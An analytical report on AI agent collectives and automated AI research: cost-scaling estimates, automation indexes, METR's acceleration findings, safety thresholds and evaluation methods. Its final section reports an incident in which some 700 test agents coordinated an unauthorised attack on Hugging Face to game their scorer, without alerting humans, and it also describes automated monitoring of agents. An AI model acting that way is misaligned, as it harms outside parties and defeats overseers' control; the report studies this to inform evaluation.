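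The experiment was a good test of two ways to organize a large group, but not of whether the group had to be large. Lin mentions running Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 "on their own", which probably means using one model in every role, not using a single agent. His team graded those runs only informally. He also suspects that the group's advantage comes more from giving each agent a small, clear job than from having many agents work at once. If he is right, a handful of agents working through the same list of jobs would eventually build much the same database, with fewer conflicts.

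### An open collaboration

Some large groups bring together agents that belong to different people. In a project that Hugging Face organized, more than 100 agents from around the world worked for six days, exchanged over 1,300 messages and submitted almost 500 solutions. Together they improved the target score fivefold. The organizers built the workspace so that no agent could delete another agent's work.

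That precaution matters more here than in a company's own project, since the organizers can't control what every participant has told its agent to do. The fivefold improvement shows that such a loose group can make real progress when everyone can see the same score. How much the agents gained from each other is less clear, because the best of 500 separate attempts might also have been far better than the starting point. Comparing the collaboration with 100 agents that couldn't read each other's messages would help to measure this.

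### Was the size needed?

A single success is enough to show that a group of 10,000 agents can be made to work, which wasn't obvious beforehand, as Cursor's old group shows. But that success is very weak evidence of what 1,000 agents would have done.

The parallelization exponent, λ, gives a rough idea of how smaller groups would have done. The table assumes that 10,000 agents were needed to solve the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, that smaller groups would also have solved it eventually, and that λ lies in Ord's range of 0.5 to 0.7. It also assumes that cost is proportional to agent-hours, and uses the $6.5 million estimate for the full group.

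| Agents | Time to the proof | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 88 hours | $6.5 million |
| 1,000 | 12–18 days | $2.1–3.3 million |
| 100 | 37–92 days | $0.7–1.6 million |
| 1 | 1–6 years | $65,000–410,000 |

On these assumptions, using a tenth as many agents would have delayed the proof by one or two weeks and saved at least half the money. The problem had been open for roughly 90 years, so the delay would hardly have mattered to mathematics, though it may have mattered to OpenAI, which believed that others had already solved it.

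These numbers are only illustrative. Ord's range comes from groups running an older model, and λ may change as groups grow. A smaller group might also get stuck on an idea that a larger one would have moved past, and extra time would not help. But if the numbers are roughly right, the missing experiment would cost less than the original run.

OpenAI could repeat the search with 100 and 1,000 agents, using the same version of the model and a copy of the internet saved before the proof appeared. It would have to give every group the same help from staff, because passing on the right idea at the right moment could matter more than a tenfold difference in size. It would also need several runs of each size, since a group may succeed or fail by luck. Several runs on somewhat easier problems would probably be more informative than one attempt to repeat the Navier–Stokes result.

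## When does a whole laboratory's research count as automated?

A laboratory's research could count as automated if AI does most of the work, if people have little left to do, or if AI makes progress much faster. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progress runs than it would without AI doing the research. These three criteria can lead to very different conclusions about the same laboratory.

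Suppose a laboratory needs 26 weeks to produce each new model. Its staff spend 8 weeks writing code, preparing data and analysing small experiments. The main training run takes 13 weeks, and managers spend 5 weeks choosing a direction and judging the results. The staff work makes up 950 of the project's 1,000 tasks. If AI did all 950 instantly, it would be doing 95% of the tasks, but the next model would still take 18 weeks, so progress would be only 1.44 times faster.

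The same laboratory could gain more from an AI that did only one task in a thousand. If that task produced an idea that cut the training run from 13 weeks to 3, the model would be ready in 16 weeks, and progress would be 1.6 times faster. If AI instead replaced every member of staff but worked at their pace, research would go no faster, even though people would have no role in it.

AI researchers often describe automation by the role left to humans. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 17 of whom expected a similar progression. AI would first speed up researchers who still had to oversee everything it did. It would then handle parts of a project alone while people set the overall direction, and finally carry out complete research cycles. One professor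 expected that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try hard to remove people.

People may also insist on keeping a role that the research doesn't need. A laboratory might require a person to sign off on every large training run, even if the AI would make better decisions. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a possible future in which people keep control of the direction while a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Such a company would be almost fully automated if measured by the share of work AI does, even though people would still be in charge.

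### How much faster could research go?

If AI reduces a share f of working time to nothing, and everything else takes as long as before, the work goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)

This is Amdahl's law, with the work that AI can't do as the sequential part. If AI does its share f of the work k times faster than people, rather than instantly, the speedup is 1 / (1 − f + f/k). The table shows both cases.

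| Share of working time that AI takes over | Speed-up if AI is instantaneous | Speed-up if AI is four times faster than people |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.9 |

The remaining human work matters more as automation advances. Raising the automated share of the work from 80% to 90% doubles the possible speed-up, and raising it from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. A laboratory can therefore automate most of its work without a dramatic change in pace, then speed up suddenly when it automates the last few tasks.

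The formula only covers doing the same work sooner. AI can also help a laboratory choose better work, and Chan and colleagues note that AI systems already predict better than experts, in some situations, which research ideas will succeed. A laboratory that wasted fewer experiments could beat the limit in the table. A laboratory could also fall short of that limit, because better tools for writing code don't help much if researchers then have to wait for chips to run it.

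### What does it mean for Claude to "lead" 26% of the work?

In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype called the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* At the lowest level, AL0, AI isn't involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. AL5 would require AI to find a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement.

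Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, including the roughly two thirds on which people and Claude collaborated. The rest involved Claude only lightly or not at all. Anthropic found no area of its research and development at AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. A rating model might easily give Claude too much credit for a task that a person had rescued without saying so. But if the model overrated Claude equally in February and August, the large rise is real even if the 26% is too high.

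The 26% can't go into the formula as a share of time, because tasks differ in length and AI probably takes over the short ones first. Suppose a team has 80 tasks that take a person one hour each and 20 that take 16 hours each, 400 hours in all. If AI does all 80 short tasks instantly, it has done 80% of the tasks but saved only 20% of the time, and the team works 1.25 times faster. Weighting each task by the time a person would need gives a share of 20%.

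Even when Claude leads a task, somebody still has to write the request, supervise the work and check the result. Some of Claude's tasks may also be ones that nobody would have done before. If the team in the example adds 300 small tasks because they now take little effort, AI's share of tasks rises from 80% to 95%, but research gets faster only if those tasks turn out to be useful.

A share of work can also understate the effect of AI. Claude may save a lot of time on tasks where it collaborates but doesn't lead, and an index that counts only the 26% would leave out those savings.

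Anthropic also disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform alone. People can't watch that many agents directly. An automated monitor checks each action before the agent takes it, and a separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a human. So a person supervises work at AL4 fairly loosely, mostly by setting the task and judging the result.

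### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a more capable AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has reached the first goal by its own measurements. It defines a "research intern" as an AI system that works on clearly specified research problems under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

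The definition describes what a system can do when somebody else has defined the problem. It doesn't specify a share of the laboratory's work or a speed-up, so OpenAI could meet it without making research faster. It also allows a good deal of help. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, and these tasks are much shorter than "a few days". The figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, so they could overstate or understate the agents' abilities.

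OpenAI's goal for 2028 is an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" to advance both AI and research on making it safe. If this system ran all the experiments but people still chose among its proposals, OpenAI could reasonably claim to have met its goal, though the laboratory wouldn't be at AL5.

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. When the company sorted its coding agents' tokens by type of work, it found that use for technical help and monitoring training runs had grown a lot since January, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total.

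That fraction is a weak measure of who does the planning, because planning would use few tokens even if agents did all of it. A decision to abandon a project may take one sentence, while a script for processing data takes thousands of words. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence.

Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has ended its sessions to spend the time improving its systems. Agents have evidently taken over part of the work of fixing these experiments. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

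### Why doesn't more activity produce as much more research?

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human work. An agent that runs nonstop works three eight-hour days every 24 hours, so this is roughly one agent running continuously for each person at work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends a whole day on a failed approach still adds three workdays to the total.

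Anthropic's figures are similar. According to an October 2026 company study described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents worked more total hours than humans for the first time in March. By August, the agents that employees were directing interactively worked six times as many hours as the employees did. The Russian report *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) notes that these are hours of computation and tool use, with no proof that the work was useful.

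The same study suggests why so many agent-hours don't translate directly into progress. Interactive agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give an instruction, a decision or an approval. People can't always answer at once because they have other sessions to attend to. In some teams, reading everything that interactive sessions with Claude produced could take more than half the working week. Setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring.

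The gap is also large for code. In *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, Rai reports figures from the company's filing for its stock-market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026. From July through September, the company added more than 45 times as much code per engineer per day as it had in 2024, but nobody at Anthropic claims that its models are improving 45 times faster.

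A larger volume of code must be worth something, though. When Anthropic reported an eightfold increase in merged code per contributor earlier in 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in a note for METR that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implied that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive. An engineer who can produce code with little effort will write a lot of code that wasn't worth writing before. Some of it will be useful, but its average value will be lower, so line counts become a less reliable measure of progress as engineers add more of it.

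Experiments are closer to research output than code is, and Naam cites a 1.6-fold rise in experiments at OpenAI, far smaller than the 124-fold rise in tokens. He also notes that the company's models need human help on much shorter research tasks than coding tests would suggest. OpenAI reports that experiments in August reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but it warns that its computing power also grew considerably over that time, so agents may not account for the whole rise.

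Counting experiments may understate how useful agents are. OpenAI counts experiments per active experimenter, so if agents enable more people to run experiments, the total rises but the average may not. The experiments may also be better designed, or fewer of them may be ruined by bugs. A laboratory short of chips should want its agents to make each experiment more informative, which a simple count wouldn't measure.

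### How much faster is Anthropic's research?

The best evidence on speed comes from an outside group, METR. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. The work involved two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment except free tokens, which it mostly used to analyse the data.

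METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are probably improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

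Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to the tests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks whose results are easy to check. It also says that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

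METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Comparing current progress with past progress therefore doesn't exactly measure how much AI speeds up research. If progress has gone from one unit a year to two, and AI is responsible for 0.8 of the extra unit, Anthropic would now be progressing at 1.2 units a year without that contribution. AI would then have made progress 1.67 times as fast, rather than twice as fast. But AI was already helping before October 2025, so the speed-up compared with no AI at all would be somewhat higher.

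These figures also show that the automation index isn't a limit on how much AI can speed up research. If Claude led 26% of working time and did nothing else, progress could go at most 1.35 times faster. But if that 26% took no time, 64% was collaborative and 10% was unchanged, making the collaborative work 1.6 times faster would double the overall speed. This is only an illustration, because the index's shares aren't shares of time. It fits METR's finding that researchers mainly use AI as an assistant, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as seeing "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

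Anthropic's staff think AI helps them far more than this. In informal Slack polls, users of its most capable internal model said AI made them around 12 times as productive, about twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

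Both figures could be right. If AI makes people 12 times faster at work that takes up a little over half of the time progress requires, and the rest is unchanged, the company progresses twice as fast. For example, a developer who finishes an experiment's code in twenty minutes instead of four hours still has to wait for the experiment to run.

Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company says the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors care a great deal about how fast its models improve. Readers have to trust METR's judgment, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

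Looking only at released models wouldn't solve the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change in pace, could explain their scores. The case for a sustained acceleration depends on newer internal models. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 partly because METR included those models, so the difference doesn't show how quickly research sped up between the two reports.

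Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people, less than a year away. METR found no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, which it changed several times during the assessment. A doubled pace is also weak evidence of when the human role will end. Anthropic reached that pace mainly by making its researchers faster, and AI might keep speeding them up for years without being able to choose a good research direction.

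### Have the companies crossed their own thresholds?

The three leading American developers have safety frameworks that set levels of AI ability at which the companies should take extra precautions. The frameworks are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each includes thresholds for AI research. The companies revise these documents, so the table gives the date of each version.

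| Framework | Threshold for AI research | Model or organization? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Mostly the organization, because the effect depends on its researchers and how they work |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Either a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024, kept up for several months | The agent's ability belongs to the model; the pace belongs to the organization |
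| Anthropic, February 2026 | AI that can fully automate the work of large, top-tier research teams, or otherwise dramatically accelerate it | Automation is mainly a property of the model; acceleration also depends on the organization |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, "acceleration" | Developers have used the model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past | The organization |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, "automation" | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that focuses on improving AI, at about the same cost | Mainly the model, though the cost also depends on the company's chips |

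A company could test whether a model can do a research team's job before letting its staff use it, but it can't measure a change in its own pace of research until staff have used the model for some time. Two companies with the same model could also get different results, for instance if one had ten times as many chips for experiments. And a company could cross an acceleration threshold without a new model, by organizing its agents better.

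None of the thresholds depends on the share of work that AI does, so a company that reports that AI writes 90% of its code or does 26% of its research hasn't shown whether it has crossed one. OpenAI's "High" threshold may be the closest to everyday experience. An AI research intern that needs direction still sounds weaker than the excellent mid-career engineer in that threshold, but many interns running at once might help a researcher just as much.

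The critical pace differs between companies. OpenAI's threshold is five times the pace of 2024. By the bottleneck arithmetic, reaching it without better research choices would mean cutting the time a new generation takes by 80%. Anthropic's reports compare its progress with a factor of two, which would mean cutting that time by half. If METR's central estimate also held for OpenAI, OpenAI would still be far from its threshold, while Anthropic would be at its own.

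How near Anthropic is to that line is disputed. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less definite. The company's central estimate there was slightly below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called an overall figure above two "plausible". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

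After METR's November assessment, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Whether she is right may depend on the baseline. METR's central estimate is a factor of two compared with Anthropic's own past. If the threshold counts only the acceleration that AI caused since October 2025, the same estimate comes to about 1.67, although METR's upper figure of 3 would still put it above two. These estimates are too uncertain to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1, so a threshold of two can't give a firm answer.

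Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he stressed METR's conclusion that AI on its own can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model. He also promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed and its standing against the Responsible Scaling Policy.

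That limitation doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed an acceleration threshold. In May, METR reviewed the company's February risk report and objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". By November, METR's central estimate was that research was going about twice as fast while people still directed it, which was the situation it had warned about.

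## How could a collective be assessed before it is deployed?

A full-size test of a collective costs about as much as using it. A car maker can learn a lot about a million cars by crashing a few, but a developer that wants to know exactly what 10,000 agents can do together has to run 10,000 agents. At public prices, a full rehearsal of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run would have cost about another $6.5 million, and if it had succeeded, the actual run would have been unnecessary.

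A developer that tests a collective in its own laboratory is already deploying it. To find out whether 10,000 agents can speed up AI research, the developer has to give them research to do and access to its code and chips. If they do it well, their improvements go into the next model. Chan and colleagues point out that developers use these systems internally first, so a laboratory could automate much of its research before anyone outside noticed.

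An assessor can get part of the answer with fewer resources by testing one copy, or by testing small groups and extrapolating. The assessor can also try the agents on a real but unpublished research question, or give them access to the laboratory in stages and measure the effect of each one.

### Testing one copy

The best-known measure of a single agent is its time horizon. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. A simple form of the curve is

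chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task, a 50% chance on a 16-hour task and a 20% chance on a 64-hour task. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent can keep running. The people METR times are also new to each project, so staff who already know the code would be faster.

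This curve doesn't show what extra copies would add, because it doesn't separate tasks that an agent sometimes completes from those it never does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Extra copies would help with the mixed third, but perhaps not with the tasks it always failed. But failing six times doesn't prove that an agent can't do the task. An agent with a 10% chance of success would fail six times in a row about half the time, and at least one of a hundred copies would almost certainly succeed.

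Time horizons can also make a group look weaker than it is. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at once. Agents with a one-hour horizon could therefore do years' worth of such work. Other projects are limited by the longest piece that can't be divided. Suppose a project has 90 pieces that would each take a person 10 hours, and a final 100-hour piece that involves making everything fit together. An agent with the curve above has a 62% chance of completing each short piece, so a group that can check its work will soon finish all of them, but an agent has only a 14% chance of completing the long one.

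METR can't yet measure the best agents well. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set that METR (2026) introduced in January took people eight hours or more, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) also estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. A measured horizon of 16 hours could therefore be about 11 hours, or as low as about six.

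In November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks, although the times humans need for them are estimates. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), relying on another news report, says that GPT‑6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is well past the old ceiling, but shorter than a research project that takes months.

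The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new tests of AI for METR's researchers to use. The researchers considered none of the models' tests useful. This result may matter more than the time horizon for assessing an automated laboratory, because choosing what to test is a large part of research.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tests exaggerate progress on real work. He compares them with OpenAI's records of the research tasks its agents complete. The length of the tasks that agents completed with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. One likely reason is that test designers prefer tasks a program can score, which are tidier than most real work. Naam says little about Anthropic, which has published less detailed data.

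None of this measures cooperation. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's warning that none of the tasks in its original study involved interacting with other agents, which would probably have made them harder. A test of one copy can show that a group's members can do most parts of a project, but not whether they would put those parts together or overwrite each other's files.

### Extrapolating from smaller groups

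An evaluator can test cooperation in small groups, which take little compute to run. Suppose an evaluator gives the same test to one agent, then to groups of 10 and 100, and gets scores of 40, 50 and 57. The first tenfold increase added 10 points and the second added 7. The evaluator might assume that each further tenfold increase will also add 7 points, or that the gains will keep shrinking by 30% each time.

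| Agents | Measured score | Forecast if gains stay at 7 points | Forecast if gains keep shrinking by 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | – | – |
| 10 | 50 | – | – |
| 100 | 57 | – | – |
| 1,000 | – | 64 | 62 |
| 10,000 | – | 71 | 65 |
| 1,000,000 | – | 85 | 69 |

A six-point difference at 10,000 agents could decide whether a group reaches a milestone. If the milestone is a score of 70, the group needs about 7,200 agents under the first assumption and nearly 3 million under the second. With shrinking gains, no group of any size would score above about 73.

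Shrinking gains fit the numbers better, since the gain has already fallen once. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5, going from one agent to ten helped by far the most. But that step may be special, because it first allows agents to divide the work or check each other. If so, later gains could be smaller but steady.

Small random errors in the scores can also change the forecast a lot. If the groups of 10 and 100 had scored 49 and 58, the gains would have been equal, and continuing the trend would give 76 at 10,000 agents. If they had scored 51 and 56, the second gain would have been less than half the first, and continuing that trend would give 59. These forecasts differ by 17 points, although the scores behind them differ by only two points each. A test with 100 pass-or-fail questions typically has a random error of about 5 points.

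Before testing a larger group, an evaluator would often do better to spend the money on repeating the small runs, so that the shape of the curve is at least clear up to 100 agents. The first three runs use 111 agents in total and cost about 1% as much as a run with 10,000. A run with 1,000 agents would cost nine times as much as those three together, but the two forecasts for it are only about 2 points apart. The evaluator would need about 2,400 questions instead of 100 to reduce the random error to 1 point.

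Past research doesn't establish which curve to use when predicting a large group's performance from small trials. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit of more agents followed an S-shaped curve and another that found no universal pattern. Small trials, like Kim and colleagues' statistical model, may be more useful for choosing how to organize a large group than for forecasting what it will achieve.

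Any smooth curve is also reliable only if no new problems appear as the group grows. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a single team of 100 did worse than one of 64. More than a thousand of Cursor's agents once edited the same file. An evaluator who had tested only smaller groups would have had no reason to expect either problem.

### Trying a real research question

Automatically scored tests leave out much of what researchers do, such as deciding which evidence would settle a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to test this work too, by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the people who wrote the papers could judge the results closely because they had worked on the questions for months. Kirgis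 and colleagues call this a "shadow evaluation".

For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has changed from the data it started with. The agent could use the web and start subagents, so strictly speaking this was a test of small collectives.

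The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. In a survey beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One said it was a "huge leap" to go from a few failed signals to the claim that no signal could work.

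Both agents began with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, and gave them up too soon. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other dropped six approaches in its first 14 hours, then spent the remaining days on a paper about why they had failed. Both left more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts weren't good enough, the agents added caveats instead of starting again.

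A larger group might fix some of these faults. If one agent gives up on an idea after a small experiment, another could take it further, and a rule that every agent must pursue a different approach would stop them all settling on the same one. More copies seem less likely to help if none of them can tell a publishable result from a weak one. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one question with GPT‑5.6 Sol's "ultra" setting, which coordinates several agents, and saw most of the same failures. This time the agents spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for developing the best one.

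The AI reviewers could help a large group pick out its best work. They never accepted a draft in the agents' own review process, and they raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. But because both papers were bad, nobody knows whether these reviewers can recognize a good one. An evaluator could find out by mixing the human authors' papers in with the agents' drafts.

A few rejections are also weak evidence of what thousands of copies could do. If one attempt in 20 succeeded, 20 failures in a row would be unsurprising, but a thousand copies making one attempt each would produce about 50 good papers. An evaluator would need about 3,000 failures in a row to be reasonably sure that the success rate is below one in a thousand, and experts who spend days on each paper can't grade that many.

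The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near, and they have released most of their materials so that others can judge. Anonymous peer review, the usual alternative, has serious problems too. When NeurIPS gave the same papers to two committees, the results suggested that a second committee would have rejected about half the accepted papers. A developer could also submit hundreds of papers and report only the accepted ones, which is much easier with a large group of agents.

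A laboratory could test a collective on its own finished but unpublished projects. It could give the same question to groups of 1, 10 and 100 agents and compare their answers with what its staff found. The questions would stay secret, and the test wouldn't be a deployment because the work would already be done. Somebody outside the laboratory should choose the projects, because the laboratory could pick ones that suit its agents.

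### Letting the collective in by stages

The most realistic evidence comes from giving the collective real work. A laboratory could measure how much a hundred agents speed up its research before moving to a thousand. It would need to use the same version of the model throughout, or it couldn't tell whether a change in speed came from the larger group or the newer model.

A laboratory could measure the effect of group size by assigning sizes at random. Suppose it has 40 similar projects and gives half of them 10 agents each and the other half 100. If the first half take ten weeks on average and the second half eight, the larger groups are 1.25 times faster. But giving every project 100 agents might not speed up the whole laboratory that much, because the larger groups may have finished sooner partly by taking chips that the smaller groups were waiting for.

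Staging works only if the laboratory waits for the results. METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce its rough estimate of the speed-up. By Anthropic's own index, the share of its research work that Claude leads had risen from almost nothing to a quarter in half a year, so a measurement that slow is out of date by the time it is finished. A developer that paused for three months at every stage would get better information, but its rivals would catch up.

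Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit companies' control over this decision. They could require adequate safety measures before a company expands its automated research, or limit how much AI abilities may grow in a given period. They could also require some tests to run on networks with no outside connection. That would make early stages safer but rule out research that needs the internet.

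Even a careful trial measures only the stages that have already happened. If a thousand agents work well, the laboratory still has to extrapolate to ten thousand, and by then it already relies on the first thousand for its own work.

### What should an evaluator decide beforehand?

An evaluator who chooses the details of an assessment after seeing the results can make a group look almost as good or as bad as they like. The choice of tasks may matter most. In tests by Kim and colleagues, groups of agents did far better than a single agent on financial analysis and far worse on a planning game. The tasks should therefore include both work that divides easily and work in which each step depends on the last, in roughly the proportions the group will face once deployed.

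The budget can also decide the result. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the amount of money at which people and an AI agent would achieve equal improvements. The agent is the better buy only below that amount. METR tested the metric on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models worked on the same problem with up to $10,000 each, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

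The best of these agents would have looked cheaper than humans in an evaluation with a $1,000 budget, but more expensive in one with a $10,000 budget. The human figure is very uncertain because it depends largely on interviews with two contributors and one model's estimates. But the measure would suit collectives well because it counts wages, experiments and the cost of running agents in dollars, so a group gets no credit for doing better only by spending more.

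Evaluators should also write down their curve, and the score it predicts, before they run the larger group. In the invented example, an evaluator who predicted 71 and got 65 would know that the assumption of steady gains was wrong. If evaluators draw the curve afterwards, they can make it fit any score, and they will learn nothing about how the next larger group will perform.

The decision about when to stop a test can also affect its result. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents an extra day after seeing that the first drafts fell short. That was reasonable, because they wanted to see the agents at their best and they reported the change. But in a comparison between one agent and a hundred, giving only one side an extra day would bias the result. Repeating a run until it succeeds is just as misleading, because a group with a 10% chance of success on each run will succeed at least once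 in ten runs about 65% of the time.

The evaluator should decide who has the authority to end a run and which events would end it immediately regardless of its scores, such as agents reaching a system outside the test.

### Does a well-behaved copy make a well-behaved group?

In July 2026, OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on computer security tests, with each intended to work alone. The agents found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. The tests were meant to measure the agents' abilities, so the damage came from an assessment rather than a product.

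METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published an investigation in August. In his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents most often joined the effort to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could trick the scorer. MINT Research's *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face* adds that agents recognized they were exceeding their authorization. At most six considered telling a human, and none did. OpenAI says the effort didn't improve the agents' scores.

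These agents weren't a collective when the tests began, because nobody had given them a common goal. An assessor looking only for groups that OpenAI had set up on purpose would have found none.

A test of one copy could easily have missed the danger. If each agent had a one in a thousand chance of starting an attack like this, a single test would almost always go well, but the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would start it is about 70%. The others would then see their peers already attacking, which never happens to an agent tested alone. MINT Research reports that more than 90% of the 533 agents using the shared message board during the attack took part. The chance of joining may thus be hundreds of times higher than the chance of starting.

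An evaluator doesn't need a large group to test whether a copy would join others in breaking the rules. It is enough to show one copy messages from invented colleagues who propose breaking them, and to observe what it does. The test should vary the number of colleagues and how long they have been proposing this. Results might differ greatly between models. Most of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased model that the investigators call highly persistent, and GPT‑5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity.

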